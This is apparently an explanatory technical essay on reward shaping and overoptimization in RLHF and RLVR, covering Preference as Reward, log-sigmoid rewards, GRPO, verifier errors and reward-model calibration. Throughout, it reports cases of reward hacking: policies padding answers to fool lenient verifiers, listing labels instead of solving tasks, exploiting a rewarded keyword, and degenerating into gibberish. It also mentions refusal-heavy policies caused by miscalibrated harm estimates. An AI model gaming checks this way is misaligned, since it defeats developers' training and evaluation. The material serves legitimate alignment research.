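### Paying the policy a probability

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference as Reward (PAR). The reference policy answers each prompt too, and the policy being trained earns

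reward = σ(r(policy's response) − r(reference response))

averaged over the reference responses if there are several. This is the reward model's own probability that people would prefer the policy's response. It starts near 0.5, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference policy, and it can't exceed 1.

Near any score, the sigmoid reward behaves like the raw score multiplied by the slope of the curve. Shrinking a reward has the same effect as raising β, so as the curve flattens at higher scores, the KL penalty effectively grows. The last column shows the equivalent penalty on the raw score for the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used.

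| Score above the reference response | Reward | Slope | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 15 |

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. After one epoch of training, a language model compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench scores range from 0 to 10.

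| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Sigmoid of centered score (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Score from a weight-averaged reward model | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.7 |
| Log of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Score standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
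| Score clipped near the running mean | 0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |

Training on the reward model's raw score ruined the policy even as the score kept rising. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, one policy trained this way began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Two methods that instead changed how the reward model was trained, including one meant to remove its bias toward length, also ended with win rates of 0%.

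### Why clipping failed

Clipping bounds the reward and still failed, so a bound alone isn't enough. Fu and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but their formula suggests that clipping failed because the limits moved with the policy. They clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the mean and kept updating the mean and standard deviation during training.

Suppose scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The limits are then 1 and 3, and a response that scores 3 earns the maximum. Once the policy has learned to average 5, the limits are 4 and 6, and the same response earns the minimum. The range of rewards stays narrow, but the policy can always earn more by scoring higher. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score substantially reduced overoptimization, which fits this explanation.

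Min-max scaling also relies on running statistics, yet it did nearly as well as PAR. It divides scores by the range seen so far, which has the effect of multiplying β by that range. If scores spanned 20 points, a β of 0.005 would act like 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores lowered the score and improved the win rate. Min-max scaling may therefore have worked by strengthening the KL penalty. Standardizing divides the scores by a smaller number, so it may have strengthened the penalty too little.

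The shape of the curve also matters. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid, shifted so that it rises mainly around 3 points above the reference response's score. Its slope is 0.0004 at that score and 0.75 three points higher. The policy learned slowly at first and overoptimized later, although its reward never exceeded 1.

Centering matters because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If typical responses to a prompt score 6, an uncentered sigmoid gives them all rewards above 0.99, which leaves little room for the reward to increase on that prompt. PAR with a single reference response did much better than an uncentered sigmoid, and using up to ten references made little further difference.

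### How long the protection lasts

PAR mainly prolonged good performance. Fu and colleagues report that it barely improved the best checkpoint's win rate. When they extended training to a second epoch, win rates stayed high under PAR but fell under min-max scaling and the weight-averaged reward model. They suggest stopping training when the training reward levels off, so the developer doesn't have to run repeated outside evaluations.

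PAR still leaves an incentive to exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose a flawed response scores 10 points above the reference response and the best sound response scores 2 above it. Their rewards under PAR are 0.99995 and 0.88. With β at 0.005, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flawed response against the sound one by about 22 billion. If sound responses can score 5 above the reference, the factor is only 3.8. A sigmoid therefore keeps the best policy from strongly favoring flawed responses only if sound responses can reach the flat part of the curve. Otherwise it delays the exploitation, which may be enough for a short training run.

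An appendix compares the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's responses with their win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3, another language model. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened once the prediction passed about 80%. This corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.16, still almost two thirds of its maximum. So PAR keeps rewarding higher scores well after they have become unreliable. The check is also loose, because a predicted win rate can be right on average even if the predictions for individual responses are wrong.

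### With and without a critic

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict a response's reward, and updates the policy based on how the actual reward differs from that prediction. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards are hard for the critic to learn, and the critic's loss was smaller and steadier under PAR. Their supporting theorem explains little, because it only limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million.

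A second set of experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and four base models. With PPO on raw scores, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B first overoptimized and then collapsed, with both the score and the win rate falling. PAR prevented this. A collapse in which the score itself falls isn't overoptimization, so part of PAR's advantage came from keeping training stable. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either reward, and PAR didn't clearly help it.

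PAR also made less difference with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Bounding the reward with PAR helped Llama 3.1 8B but not Qwen3-4B-Base. Under GRPO, Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, but ended near 62% with PAR. DPO reached 74%. For Qwen, raw scores did slightly better than PAR (84% against 81%).

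Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for the critic explanation. But dividing by the standard deviation also undoes much of the sigmoid's effect, as this example with a group of five responses shows.

| Score above the reference response | Sigmoid reward | Advantage from raw scores | Advantage from sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −1.41 | −1.88 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | −0.71 | −0.15 |
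| 7 | 0.9991 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 1.41 | 0.81 |

The sigmoid rewards differ by less than 0.01, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scales these differences up to the usual size. The policy still gains less from moving from 8 to 9 than it would with raw scores, but the training signal no longer fades as scores rise. Switching to GRPO therefore removes the critic and weakens the saturation at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

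An independent test has the same problem. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used PAR as one of the baselines for its own method and trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, PAR raised the average judge score from 0.835 to 0.849 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the 4-billion one. But the reward model's average scores were only about 0.05 before training and 0.08 after it. If individual scores were similarly small and nobody rescaled them, the sigmoid was almost a straight line over that range. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then have made PAR nearly identical to the raw score, so the gains could be due to chance.

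Zhou and colleagues also tested PAR on math problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A sigmoid turns these into two other numbers, but the standard GRPO formula still gives the same advantages. PAR scored 0.5 points lower than the baseline for the smaller model and 0.2 points higher for the larger one, and these differences give an idea of how much results vary between identical runs.

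Overoptimization can occur without a critic or division by the standard deviation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a run in which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used neither and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on raw Bradley-Terry scores. The reward model's scores rose throughout, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark for mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. Its score on a creative writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost all the policy's stories contained the word "galactic".

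Baldo and colleagues had a language model review the policy's responses during training, describe suspicious habits and subtract a penalty for each. With these penalties, the peaks rose to 3.92 and 62.1, and the final results were better than the peaks from training on the raw score. Unlike a sigmoid of a single score, the penalties can change which response ranks higher. They didn't test PAR, so there is no direct comparison.

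### The log-sigmoid and sums of rewards

PAR had a predecessor that is bounded only from above. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what the trained policy should produce. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and want the policy to sample from the reference policy's good responses:

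π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(y is good)^(1/β)

The KL-penalized policy, which reweights the reference policy by exp(reward / β), has this form if the reward is the log of that probability:

reward = log σ(r(response) − r(reference response))

When a response scores far below the reference response, the log-sigmoid reward rises almost point for point with the score. Above the reference, the reward flattens out and never exceeds zero. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by 1.01.

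The log-sigmoid is especially useful when a developer adds rewards for several qualities, because adding logs multiplies probabilities. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, the sum is the log of the chance that a response is good on both. In an example from the paper, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the log-sigmoid favors the balanced response because its chance of being good on both is about 1.8 times as high (81% versus 45%).

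PAR's ordinary sigmoid would also favor the balanced response in this example, but it limits the penalty for doing very badly on one quality. Suppose instead that one response has a 99% chance of being helpful and a 0.1% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 50% and 45%. Adding the probabilities gives 0.99 and 0.95, so the harmful response wins. Multiplying them gives 0.1% and 22.5%, so the balanced response wins. The lack of a lower bound is an advantage here because failure on one quality can outweigh any success on the other.

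Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's dialogues with PPO, using a range of KL penalties for each reward. They centered each score by subtracting a reference score. For harmlessness, the reference score came from variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At every KL distance from the starting model, policies trained on the log-sigmoid of the centered score had higher win rates than those trained on raw scores, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model. They also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Centering alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than raw scores.

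The log-sigmoid also improved best-of-n when the rewards for both qualities were summed. Best-of-n policies stayed close enough to the starting model that there was little overoptimization, so Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to a better way of combining the two rewards.

These results are consistent with the log-sigmoid's poor performance in Fu and colleagues' comparison, which tested it at only one β. At high scores, the log-sigmoid flattens at almost the same rate as the sigmoid. But its reference point was the 85th percentile instead of a typical response, so it began to flatten later. If that percentile lay 1 point above a typical response, its slope at high scores would have been about 2.7 times PAR's. Wang and colleagues would probably have found a better setting in their sweep.

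### Win probability as the objective

PAR converts scores into a win probability. Nash learning from human feedback leaves out the scores and trains a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. Calandriello and colleagues describe the training objective as a game between two policies. Each earns the probability that its response beats the other's, minus a KL penalty for its own distance from the reference policy and plus one for its opponent's. At the equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing, the policy satisfies

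π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π) / β)

The policy appears on both sides because it plays against itself. Self-play handles circular preferences, which no set of scores can represent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by equal margins, and the reference policy produces all three equally often, then the equilibrium policy does too.

The moving opponent removes PAR's saturation, though. For two responses that score 10 and 11 points above the original reference response, PAR's rewards differ by only 0.00003. If the policy has improved enough that its opponent also scores 10 points above the reference, the first response has a 50% chance of winning and the second 73%. The reward never exceeds 1, but as with the moving clip limits, the policy can always gain more by scoring higher. Any protection has to come from the KL penalty, which works better with a bounded reward than with raw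 scores. Nash-MD, one algorithm for this game, also draws the opponent's responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies.

In the summarization experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, Nash-MD beat reinforcement learning on ordinary scores in 73% of comparisons. A version of IPO that draws its pairs from the current policy, and has the same equilibrium as self-play, won 79%. But DPO and SLiC also won 73%, although neither optimizes win probability. The reinforcement learning baseline was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers selected its checkpoint after 10,000 steps and then chose the other methods' checkpoints, from up to 30,000 steps, by how well they did against it.

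A high predicted win rate is also weak evidence of quality. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that when the same reward model selects and judges the responses, best-of-n beats the policy it samples from with probability n/(n + 1). With 99 draws, that is 99%, even if the scores are random.

Win rates can also serve as rewards in GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute overoptimization in image generation to this division because it magnifies tiny score differences between similar images. They use a pairwise model to compare all images in a group, then reward each image with its share of wins. This reduced overoptimization and raised the overall score on their benchmark by 5.8 points.

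However, win shares don't make the policy more cautious about close comparisons. If the verdicts are consistent, five images always earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whether nearly identical or very different, and GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. The improvement more likely comes from better rankings, since the researchers argue that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each separately.

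The average win share in a group is always 50%, so no policy can raise it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO still trains on such a reward and amplifies it slightly. A developer can't decide when to stop training by waiting for the average reward to level off, as they can with PAR, because the average is flat from the beginning.

### Calibration, steadier training or less optimization

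If PAR works because its rewards are good forecasts, the scale of the scores should matter. With raw rewards, a developer can cancel any rescaling by adjusting β. But with PAR, doubling the scores makes the sigmoid flatten twice as soon, and adjusting β can't restore the original curve. Temperature scaling could therefore improve a policy trained with PAR.

A fair comparison would train policies on raw and sigmoid rewards over a range of β, using GRPO without standard deviation normalization, and plot true quality against KL distance. If the sigmoid only reduces optimization, the two curves should coincide, with the sigmoid policies stopping at smaller KL distances. If it mainly helps the critic, its advantage should appear under PPO but not under GRPO. If calibration matters, the sigmoid should work better at the temperature that fits individual human votes than at half or double that temperature.

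No experiment described here does all of this. Less optimization can explain why higher KL penalties and fixed ceilings also helped in Fu and colleagues' experiments, but not why the log-sigmoid did better than raw scores at the same KL distance. In that comparison, the log-sigmoid policies had fewer very high and very low scores, which suggests that saturation also redirects training toward prompts where the policy is still doing badly.

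Research on a different method shows that the course a policy takes during training can matter, as well as how far it ends up from where it started. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained summarizers without a critic and periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. Doing this i times has, in theory, the same optimum as a single run with a penalty of β/i, but no fixed β matched it for a 1-billion-parameter model, whose win rate against reference summaries rose from 62% to 78%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family did not improve. The reward model was more accurate on the policy's responses when the training gradients were small, so steadier training may help even without a critic.

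Calibration has the least support. Fu and colleagues also tried steeper curves, including tanh, which amounts to doubling the scores before applying a sigmoid. Centered versions consistently beat uncentered ones, but the best steepness is still unknown, and nobody fitted it to human votes.

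## When is near-certainty justified, and what does too much caution cost?

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any statement a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone makes it true or false. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". New evidence changes a belief by multiplying its odds, and no finite factor can change odds of zero or infinity. Someone who assigns zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese could not change their mind even if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

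A reward model satisfies the rule automatically, because the logistic function never reaches 0 or 1 at a finite gap. Rounding can still break the rule, since in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, the probability rounds to 1 once the gap passes about 6.2. The practical question is how close to 1 the probability should get, given the evidence.

### How much evidence 99% takes

Suppose people compared 300 pairs of the same kind and preferred the expected response every time. If the true rate of dissent were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the result rules out only dissent rates above about 1%. With n pairs and no dissent, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

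| Probability to establish | Reward gap | Pairs needed without a dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | about 30 |
| 99% | 4.6 | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | about 30,000 |

A single dissent raises the requirement for 99% from 300 pairs to about 470, and two dissents raise it to about 630.

A best estimate of 99% takes less evidence. If all win rates start out equally likely, n wins in a row give an estimate of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 99% after 98 wins. But 98 wins in a row are still compatible with a dissent rate of 3%.

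Both calculations assume that the test pairs are independent and resemble the pairs the model will score later. Policy training breaks this assumption because it favors exceptions that earn a high score. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which looks for errors in automatic checkers, warns that a checker that accepts no wrong answers in its tests may still accept some that the tests didn't include.

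### A correct answer against a wrong one

Math and code look like the best candidates for near-certainty. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests, and the result replaces the reward model's score. The certainty is about whether a response passed the check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how such checks fail.

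At least 99% of the answers accepted by programs that compare math answers are right, but these programs also reject 7 to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation or formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65% of correct answers.

Suppose half of all responses are correct, the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones, and 99% of the responses it accepts are correct. About 9% of the responses it rejects are then correct. If the checker's errors on two responses are independent, an accepted response is at least as good as a rejected one 99.9% of the time. But in about one pair in ten, both are right or both are wrong. If a coin flip settles these ties, the accepted response wins 95% of the time, which justifies a reward gap of 2.9. If the checker accepted only 45% of correct responses with the same precision, the accepted response would win 82% of the time.

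Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, more often err by accepting wrong work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that 25 to 28.5% of audited tasks from two public coding benchmarks had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors don't average out, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Language models acting as judges can be even easier to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response that was only a single colon.

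The survey's main conclusion is that it matters less how often a checker errs than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. If a checker randomly accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

1 − f − m

With f at 20% and m at 10%, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the policy still learns in the right direction. In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions only lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy on a math test from 76% to 72%. In another, accuracy was 0.6% instead of 86% when a checker wrongly rewarded the word "python".

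Lowering the checker's confidence doesn't help with the second kind of error, because a wrong answer with the right keyword would still get the same reward as a correct one.

Training records don't reveal the problem either, since wrongly accepted answers and correct ones both count as passes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect accepted errors. They add audits that check whether some responses are correct. In their experiments, a correction based on these partial audits reduced accepted errors and made correct responses more common.

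In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model against deliberately weakened verifiers. They also scored every response with an exact verifier, so they could see when the two scores diverged. Under one lenient verifier, the model learned to pad its answers. The lenient score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The size of that fall is uncertain because there were only 96 test episodes.

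### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Even a sound test may check less than people want. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had in fact merged. A developer can therefore be certain that a patch passed the tests and still have only about an even chance that it meets the maintainers' standard.

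A patch that passes its tests is much more likely to be correct than one that fails. In a small check of failing patches, METR found that the tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. But with so small a sample, the true error rate could be as high as 16%, so the result can't justify 99% confidence that the passing patch is better. And when both patches pass, the tests don't distinguish between them.

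The replacement for a faulty test may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work because they required details missing from the instructions, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

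A correct answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a proof and for a lucky guess that reaches the same answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a reward encourages a model to guess or to fabricate the steps.

### A unanimous panel

If five annotators all choose response A, the formula for wins in a row gives an estimated 6/7 (86%) chance that the next person will too, which justifies a reward gap of 1.8 rather than certainty. With 25 unanimous votes, the estimate rises to 96%.

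A developer can justify a higher probability by pooling pairs. One way is to take every pair on which the first four annotators agreed and count how often a fifth agreed with them. If the fifth agreed on all 300 such pairs, a probability of 99% would be reasonable for other pairs on which four annotators agree, even without a fifth vote.

Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent evidence, because they made the same mistakes. By the same formula, nine independent votes for A would justify 91% confidence that A is better, but two would justify only 75%.

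### A plain breach of instructions

Suppose a user asks for at most 100 words, and one response has 90 words while the other has 400. A program can check with certainty which response complied, but not which is better, since the shorter one might be wrong or the user might have cared more about completeness than the exact limit.

Policies also learn to pass a check without doing the task it is meant to test. On a logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule predicted. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

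Many instructions need judgment, so developers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge whether a response meets each one. In a medical experiment covered by the survey, as the policy trained against a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet judges who compared whole answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% of prompts. A response can therefore meet more of the criteria and still be worse.

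### Differences between subjects

If checkable subjects justified more confidence, reward models should predict human choices better in math and code than in ordinary conversation. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this while validating a method for ranking language models. It tested two reward models on pairs of responses from a public chatbot arena where a person had picked the winner. One model was the arena's own, trained on more than five million human comparisons, and the other was a public model from Skywork.

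| Subject | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model | Most pairs that the arena's model could give 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% | 77% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% | 49% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% | 49% |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% | 44% |

The last column follows from calibration. A calibrated model's average confidence in the responses it prefers equals its accuracy, and its confidence is never below 50% for any pair. A calibrated model with 74.2% accuracy can therefore have 99% confidence on at most 49% of pairs, and only if its confidence is 50% on all the rest.

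The samples are small, and the math figure could be off by about 6 points either way, but its 13-point lead over everyday requests is probably not due to chance. Coding, however, was no easier to predict than everyday requests. Code can be checked by running it, but the voters may not have done so, and they were comparing whole responses, including the explanations. Having checkable answers therefore matters less than whether the recorded preferences depend on checking them.

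### The case for wider gaps

Some developers have tried to make reward gaps wider. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is the best-known case. As *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) explains, its reward model used the loss

loss = −log σ(d − m)

where d is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is a margin that developers set higher when annotators reported a stronger preference. The gap then has to be wider to reach the same loss. If 80% of the labels on a pair favor A and every label has a margin of 1, the best gap is 2.2 instead of 1.4, which implies a probability of 90%. The margin may help the model rank responses, but its gap is no longer a forecast of how people vote.

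Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, argued that ordinary reward models separate responses too little, because most of the gaps between their scores are close to zero. Margins chosen by GPT-4 raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had annotated. These gains are small, and the diagnosis is doubtful, because a model that is right 61% of the time ought to have small gaps. A gap of about 0.4 corresponds to 61% confidence.

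*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to judge how well a chatbot plays a fictional character, using a margin based on the model's own text predictions. The reward model can still generate text, and the margin is the log of how much more probable the winning response is than the losing one under those predictions. Training demands a wider gap between the two scores when the winner is more probable, and pushes less hard when the loser is. The weaker push limits the damage from a wrong label but also slows the correction of the model's own mistakes. Ranking accuracy was 13% better than with the standard loss. The method also trained the model to keep generating good dialogue and added new training pairs, so the margin may account for only part of the gain.

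### Accurate but slow to teach

A stronger argument against very small gaps is that they can slow the policy's learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses that the policy might give to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no reward variance if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write.

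Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum training time ten times as long. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small, and they prove that it can't grow quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

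A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. It shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model works quickly because it gives one good response a far higher score than all the others.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used the scores of a reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained several other reward models on different mixtures of data, and made one more by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

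| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Model trained half on the policy's own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Model trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94, but these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

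The advantage of high variance didn't last. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. In another test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance had the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores.

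These results don't require probabilities near 1. Variance also grows when the gap between two common responses widens from a 55% preference to a 75% one. Shrinking all gaps by the same factor does little harm, since a developer can compensate with a larger learning rate and a smaller β. Uneven shrinking is more harmful. Suppose a policy's two usual responses score 5 and 6 points above the reference response. A sigmoid reduces the difference between their rewards from 1 to 0.004, which makes the theorem's minimum training time about 38 times as long. This delay holds back useful learning if the second response really is better, but protects the policy if the reward model is wrong.

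Where a wide gap appears can indicate which of these is the case. Ackermann and colleagues prove that wide gaps between very similar responses add to a reward model's prediction error, provided that similar responses differ only slightly in true quality. That assumption is plausible for two nearly identical letters of condolence, but it fails for a program and a copy with one fatal bug. A rule against wide gaps between similar responses would therefore remove confidence in some of the cases where it is best justified.

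### Severity and probability

Suppose one response gives instructions for making a poison and the other refuses. A developer might be certain that the instructions work, that most people would prefer the refusal, or that someone would come to harm. These are separate claims, because the instructions might work even if hardly anyone who asks for them intends to use them, and annotators may disagree about whether refusing was right.

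The developer may still want an enormous gap because the harm would be serious, and can get one by counting serious cases more heavily in training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a loss that counts a pair once if the winner is slightly better, three times if it is better and ten times if it is much better. This weighting can teach a model to avoid bad losses, but it can also make the model's probabilities wrong. Suppose longer responses win nine comparisons slightly and lose one badly. The weighted record is 9 to 10, so a model that uses only length would give the longer response a 47% chance of winning, although longer responses won 90% of the comparisons.

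Another method turns the strength of a preference into a soft label, such as 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that both methods, like Llama 2's margin, lack an account of how people decide what to call "much better". It recommends ordinal regression, a statistical method that estimates from the data how large a difference each rating represents. This measures strength of preference better, but strength isn't the same as severity, since people can find one joke much better than another when nothing is at stake.

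The alternative is to estimate the probability of harm separately and multiply it by the size of the loss. Suppose a useful answer is worth 1 unit and a catastrophe loses 1,000. The policy should then answer only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1%. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.01 units and the policy should answer. But if a model's confidence that a response is harmless can't exceed 99%, its estimate of the expected loss is always at least 10 units, so the policy would refuse every request.

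A single case of overconfidence can do more harm than a single case of excess caution. If the true probability of catastrophe is 1% and the model puts it at 0.01%, the policy answers and loses 9 units on average, whereas refusing a safe request loses only 0.99. But if safe requests are more than about nine times as common as dangerous ones, refusing everything loses more in total than answering everything. Avoiding both losses requires a more accurate estimate, which takes evidence. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless cases of the same kind. By comparison, misjudging which of two poems people prefer loses a fraction of a unit, however confident the model is.

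A bounded reward limits how much training can change the policy, so it also limits how strongly training can discourage a dangerous response. If rewards range from 0 to 1, β is 0.5, and the reference policy produces one dangerous response for every 1,000 good ones, the trained policy would still produce at least one for every 7,400. Reducing that to one in a million requires a reward gap of about 3.5. The developer derives this gap from an acceptable level of risk, not from votes, so it shouldn't be read as a 97% preference for the good response.

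A separate penalty for harm magnifies errors in the harm estimate. With a penalty of 1,000, an error of half a percentage point changes the reward by 5 units, which is more than most differences in preference. A policy could then gain more by exploiting errors in the harm estimate than by writing better answers. But the developer can audit that estimate separately and correct it without distorting the reward model's prediction of what people prefer.
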